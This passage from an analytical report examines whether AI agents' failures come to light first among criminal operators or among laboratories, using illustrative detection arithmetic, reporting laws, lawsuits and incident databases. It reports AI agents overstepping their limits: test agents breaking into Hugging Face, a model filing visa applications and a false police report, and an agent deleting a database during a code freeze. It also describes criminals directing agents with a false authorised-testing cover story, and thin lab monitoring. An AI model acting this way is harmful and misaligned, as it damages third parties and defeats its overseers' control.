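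| Laboratories | AISI let agents take many steps by themselves on the open internet | Anthropic monitored only some high-risk tests as they ran | Anthropic found April's break-in in July and contacted the victims | OpenAI used it 12 days after the notes resumed |
| Companies | Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic | Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, Anthropic found | Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, review their agents' overnight work in the morning, Anthropic reports | 60% couldn't do it quickly, in the survey that Tenable cites |
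| Hobbyists | Auto-GPT's instructions explained in 2023 how to switch approval off | The agent's owner told Shambaugh that they hadn't read the article before it appeared | The same owner left the agent running for six days, Shambaugh wrote | Yue wrote that she had to run to her computer |

Lawful users were running AI agents without approving their actions before criminals adopted the habit, often with the same tools. Hobbyists could do this from 2023, and by 2026 it was routine among professional programmers.

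It is unclear who first left capable agents running with nobody watching. The best evidence that criminals did comes from the autumn of 2025. In the Chinese espionage campaign, Claude worked for up to six hours on a task that took an operator no more than twenty minutes to review. In late September, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted as long as 25 minutes. On that comparison, the spies let agents run for much longer than ordinary programmers did. But the spies were probably working for a state, and they had built their own harness, whereas the Claude Code figures leave out lawful users who had done the same. Anthropic also advertised that September that its newest model could work on a task for more than 30 hours, which suggests that it or its customers had already let one run that long. The dates from 2026 are too close together to show who was first. The earliest of Anthropic's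 break-ins was in April, and the Zhuhai operator's unattended session was on 7 May.

No published case clearly shows that a criminal was the first to leave an agent's results unread. In the best-documented case of such neglect, Anthropic had transcripts containing evidence of a break-in for about three months before anyone noticed.

The order is unknown for the power to stop an agent. Criminals, laboratories and Yue could all eventually end a run, but hardly anyone in any of the four settings seems to have tested this power before an emergency.

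Repairing harm to other people is the only kind of correction that criminals were clearly the first to go without. But they didn't need AI agents to do so, as the 2017 WannaCry attack showed.

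## Where agent failures become visible

A criminal who doesn't repair the harm his agent does to strangers has no reason to tell anyone about it either. The fifth premise, that agents' own failures will surface first among criminals, therefore depends on other people finding out. Failures drop out at each step between the agent's mistake and a public report, so the number of public cases from any group of operators is

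public cases = agent-hours × failures per hour × chance of being noticed × chance of being recognised × chance of being published

Each chance applies only to the failures that got through the step before. The figures below are illustrative and describe an imaginary year.

| | Criminals | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that agents work | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Failures per hour | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
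| Failures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Somebody notices | 20%, leaving 200 | 80%, leaving 80 |
| Somebody recognises the agent's own doing | 10%, leaving 20 | 90%, leaving 72 |
| Somebody publishes | 50%, leaving 10 | 50%, leaving 36 |

The criminals have ten times as many failures as the laboratories, but only one in 100 of their failures becomes public, compared with 36 in 100 at the laboratories. As a result, they have fewer than a third as many public cases, and someone who counted only those cases would conclude that the laboratories have the bigger problem.

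The premise is about which group has the first public case, not which has more. If both groups start at the same time and their cases arrive at random and at steady rates, the chance that the first case comes from a criminal is 10 ÷ (10 + 36), or about 22%. A criminal case could therefore come first by chance, so a single early case would be weak evidence.

Recognition matters most in this example because it differs most between the two groups. The two totals would be equal if people recognised 36% of the criminal failures they noticed instead of 10%. The laboratories' total would fall to ten only if they noticed about 22% of their failures instead of 80%.

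The table leaves out lawful companies and hobbyists, who run far more agents than either group in it. If their agents worked for 50 million hours and failed once in 10,000 hours, and one failure in 200 became public, there would be 25 public cases.

### Hours and failures

Nobody publishes the hours that criminals' agents work. The Cairn campaign against 1,200 websites took about 27,600 agent-hours, so a million hours equals roughly 36 campaigns of that size, which isn't absurd. Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* describes other operators of Cairn. One stole a trove of credit card data, and another tried to have his agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. But the hacker behind the 1,200-website campaign was the most prolific of those Fagerland watched, so the others probably used far fewer hours.

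The failure rate is harder to guess, and even laboratories' rates vary widely. Anthropic's review of its tests works out to a real break-in in about one of every 23,500 runs, and the UK AI Security Institute's to unsanctioned acts in about one of every 12, though the two organisations counted different things.

No comparable rate exists for criminals, because people who find a criminal's failed run don't know how many other runs he started. The table uses an assumed rate of twice the laboratories' failures per hour, since many criminals use weaker models and remove approval steps. The true rate could be lower than the laboratories', because criminals would count fewer of their agents' actions as failures.

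### How criminal cases come to light

At least six of the criminal cases published in 2026 came from servers that somebody had left open, including Cairn's control panels and the Zhuhai operator's home directory. Criminals made this mistake before they had agents. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Cyberattacco ad AWS* describes how, in 2024, two independent researchers, Noam Rotem and Ran Loncar, traced a French-speaking group that had stolen passwords, keys and source code through flaws in public websites. The group used cloud storage as a shared drive for the stolen data and had failed to lock it. The article mentions no AI agent.

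Agents leave extra evidence on an open server. Unit 42 argues that the Zhuhai operator's agent created traces that manual work would not have. The agent also opened the folder to the internet itself, which is how the folder was discovered. Researchers who scan for open servers will find failures of this kind but miss most others, such as an agent losing an encryption key or attacking the wrong company.

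Decoys catch a different group, the operators who search the internet for machines to use or attack. To identify a failure, a researcher needs to see both an agent's orders and its actions, but decoys tend to show only one. Symantec saw the "Skynet" operators' orders but no agent at work, while Sysdig saw what JADEPUFFER's agent did but not its orders. Cases caught by decoys can also be slow to become public. Symantec published its summer capture only on 21 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

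A company that hosts a model can see both the instructions and the agent's response. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) describes the standing instructions he gave the agent, including a cover story about authorised security testing and rules for choosing targets. An investigator could use a file like that to check whether the agent had followed its instructions. But Anthropic was looking for misuse, and the published account covers what the criminal achieved, not where the agent departed from his wishes.

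Suppliers also know of more cases than they publish. The Zhuhai operator sent his requests to Western models through an intermediary to make them harder to trace, but OpenAI had disabled his suspected account before Unit 42 shared its findings. The public seems to have learned of this only because Unit 42 wrote about it. Even the cases suppliers publish take time to appear. Anthropic noticed the Chinese espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, according to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*, and announced it about two months later.

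Victims provide little information. Only five of the more than 100 companies that the Cairn agents broke into gave Reuters any account of an incident. The others that Reuters could identify didn't return its messages. Some may not have known about the break-ins.

An operator who runs a downloaded model on his own well-secured machine and attacks a few chosen targets avoids all of this except the victims' own investigations. He probably also reads his agent's results and fixes its mistakes in private. Careless operators' agents may well fail more often than his, so the failure rate in published cases is not a reliable estimate for all criminals.

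### Why a failure inside a crime is hard to recognise

To show that an agent did something its operator didn't want, an investigator needs to know what the operator ordered, what the agent did and, ideally, how the operator reacted. A laboratory normally has all of this in its records. Someone repairing a victim's systems usually has only traces of what the agent did, and rarely all of them.

Suppose a hospital finds that intruders have deleted a patient database. The operator may have ordered the deletion to frighten the hospital into paying, or the agent may have deleted the database by mistake and left the operator with nothing to sell. The hospital sees an empty database in both cases. If nine in ten deletions during break-ins are deliberate, an investigator who always assumes intent will be right 90% of the time but will miss every agent failure.

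Investigators also have little reason to look further. The hospital needs its data back, its insurer needs a cause, and the police need a culprit. "Criminals broke in and deleted it" is enough for all of them. That explanation can be enough for a court too, as the Morris ruling showed.

The same deletion is easier to recognize as an agent's mistake in lawful work. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze, there was no thief to blame, and Lemkin knew exactly what he had told the agent. But when a criminal's agent attacks a company by mistake, the company looks like any other victim, both to itself and to researchers who find its name in a log.

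Failures that hurt the criminal are easier to recognise, so the lost key and the open home directory are the best examples so far.

People also disagree about what to call the laboratories' failures. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes a related point. It dismisses talk of "rogue" systems and calls the attack on Hugging Face entirely foreseeable, since OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models that it knew were dangerous.

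California's argument is about who is to blame, and it can be right even if the attack was an agent failure. OpenAI didn't order the attack and would have stopped it, however foreseeable it was. Ferguson's remark is harder to reconcile with the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who found that the agents knew the attack lay outside the test. He may have meant that the agents were still pursuing a goal somebody had set, which is true. Outsiders can argue about what the agents did because logs exist, but most criminal cases have no comparable record.

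### What laboratories notice and publish

The assumption that laboratories notice 80% of their failures may be generous. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. California's complaint relies on OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report instead says an internal alert revealed the problem, though that alert also came days late.

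Publication is also slow. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic was testing submitted one visa application through a public State Department form in May 2026 and 19 more in August. Anthropic told the department in October. According to Infobae, an Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false murder report in July, which the company revealed only that autumn.

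California's complaint contains the best evidence of how much stays hidden. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this exceeds what OpenAI had disclosed and what outside researchers had found. It isn't clear what OpenAI counted as losing control, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. But if most were real agent failures, the 50% estimate for the laboratories' chance of publication is too high. The cases still exist in company records, where a regulator or court can find them later, whereas criminal operators don't keep records of their agents' failures for the authorities.

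### Who must report what

Reporting rules raise the chance that a developer's failure becomes known and do almost nothing for a criminal's.

| Who | Duty in late 2026 | Would it bring an agent failure to light? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in California | Report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only if it is very serious |
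| Developers in New York | None yet; from 1 January 2027, report a safety incident within 72 hours | Not in 2026 |
| Developers in the European Union | Makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay | If serious harm follows |
| Victims of a break-in | Tell regulators, and often the people affected, about lost personal data | It would reveal the break-in, not the agent's part in it |
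| Criminal operators | None | No |

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the state said it didn't meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

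In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company proposed a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, which is when its agents had escaped. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

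Reporting an incident to a government doesn't necessarily make it public. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. The EU's AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so its reporting duty may not cover a break-in by an unreleased model.

The US federal government has announced a broader duty without saying how it would enforce it. On 9 October 2026 the White House's new AI task force said that AI companies had to report and repair security incidents, but its statement specified no penalties, Aydogan writes. Eight days later the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches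 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories to report hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

Victims' reporting duties are much older. Under EU data-protection law, an organisation that loses personal data generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator, and every US state requires companies to tell the people affected. These rules concern what the intruder took, so a victim can comply fully without reporting whether the intruder was a person or an agent. The victim also usually cannot tell whether an agent exceeded its orders.

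### Lawsuits and investigations

Legal pressure over the laboratory incidents grew quickly in autumn 2026, though no court appears to have ruled on them by late November. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit group, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September, asking a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "without merit", according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

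The group wasn't a victim of the hack but claims harm because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. Hugging Face didn't sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing instead, as Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reports.

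The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Infobae reports that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information of more than 50 pages each on 14 October and called on Anthropic's executives to testify on 26 October. The FTC is also looking at METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. By early November it had taken no formal action against either company.

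On 16 November California became the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance. A spokesperson told NPR that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. On 18 November Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said that her state had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over concerns that uncontrolled agents had got into banks. She didn't name the banks or the other companies.

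These cases can increase or reduce how much becomes public. The figure of 80 came out because a state asked questions and then sued. But a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write less down and say less about what it finds. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI had promised in September to disclose incidents even when their significance was uncertain, and says it is cooperating with the state.

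### How incident databases count

Databases of AI incidents mostly collect news coverage, so a failure that nobody recognised can't appear in them as a failure. They also tend to group crimes with accidents. The OECD classed criminals' use of agents for credential theft and extortion as an "AI Incident" because the use of an AI system had directly led to harm. Its definition also covers malfunctions, so the attack on Hugging Face would fit the same category.

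The entry on criminals' agents records the industry, the type of harm and the kind of task, but not whether an agent went beyond its orders. A program wrote this classification. The entry also covers an entire Google report on attacks around the world in 2025 and 2026, so a count of entries would treat all of those attacks as one event.

The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a more helpful scheme, which records whether a human or an AI system caused a harm and whether the harm was intentional. Even this scheme is awkward to apply to a crime. In JADEPUFFER, a person intentionally ordered the extortion, but the loss of the key was probably unintentional and the agent's doing. A database that allows one label per event would almost certainly record the extortion. To capture the agent's failure, it would need a separate entry for each harmful act within the crime and a note of the evidence for what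 the operator wanted.

### What would confirm or refute the premise

The premise holds only if some type of agent failure appears in a criminal's records before any lawful operator reports one like it. Lawful users were the first to report the types already described, since Lemkin and Summer Yue reported their agents' failures months before the lost key and the exposed home directory became public.

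A self-copying agent that its maker can't stop would almost certainly be noticed, whoever had released it, because its spread would expose it to thousands of strangers. This happened with WannaCry. Investigators would still have to find out whether the operator had ordered the copying.

An absence of known criminal cases would be weak evidence that such failures aren't happening. In the illustrative example, 1% of criminals' failures become public. If their agents failed in some new way 100 times, there would be about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of those failures became public.

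OALABS holds the session logs of the beginner with 14 victims, and Anthropic has the records of hundreds of banned accounts. Researchers could use them to count the acts that operators didn't order and then complained about or reversed, and divide by the hours the agents worked. If lawful users' agents showed a similar rate on similar work, there would be no special reason to expect more failures from criminals' agents. A much higher rate among criminals' agents, or failures that no lawful user has reported, would support at least the part of the premise about how often criminals' agents fail.

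A criminal trial might be the best source of evidence about agent failures. A defendant who wants a lighter sentence for destroying data has a reason to prove that his agent did it on its own initiative, and he may be the only criminal who gains from having such a failure recognised. Prosecutors have a reason to check his claim against the full log.
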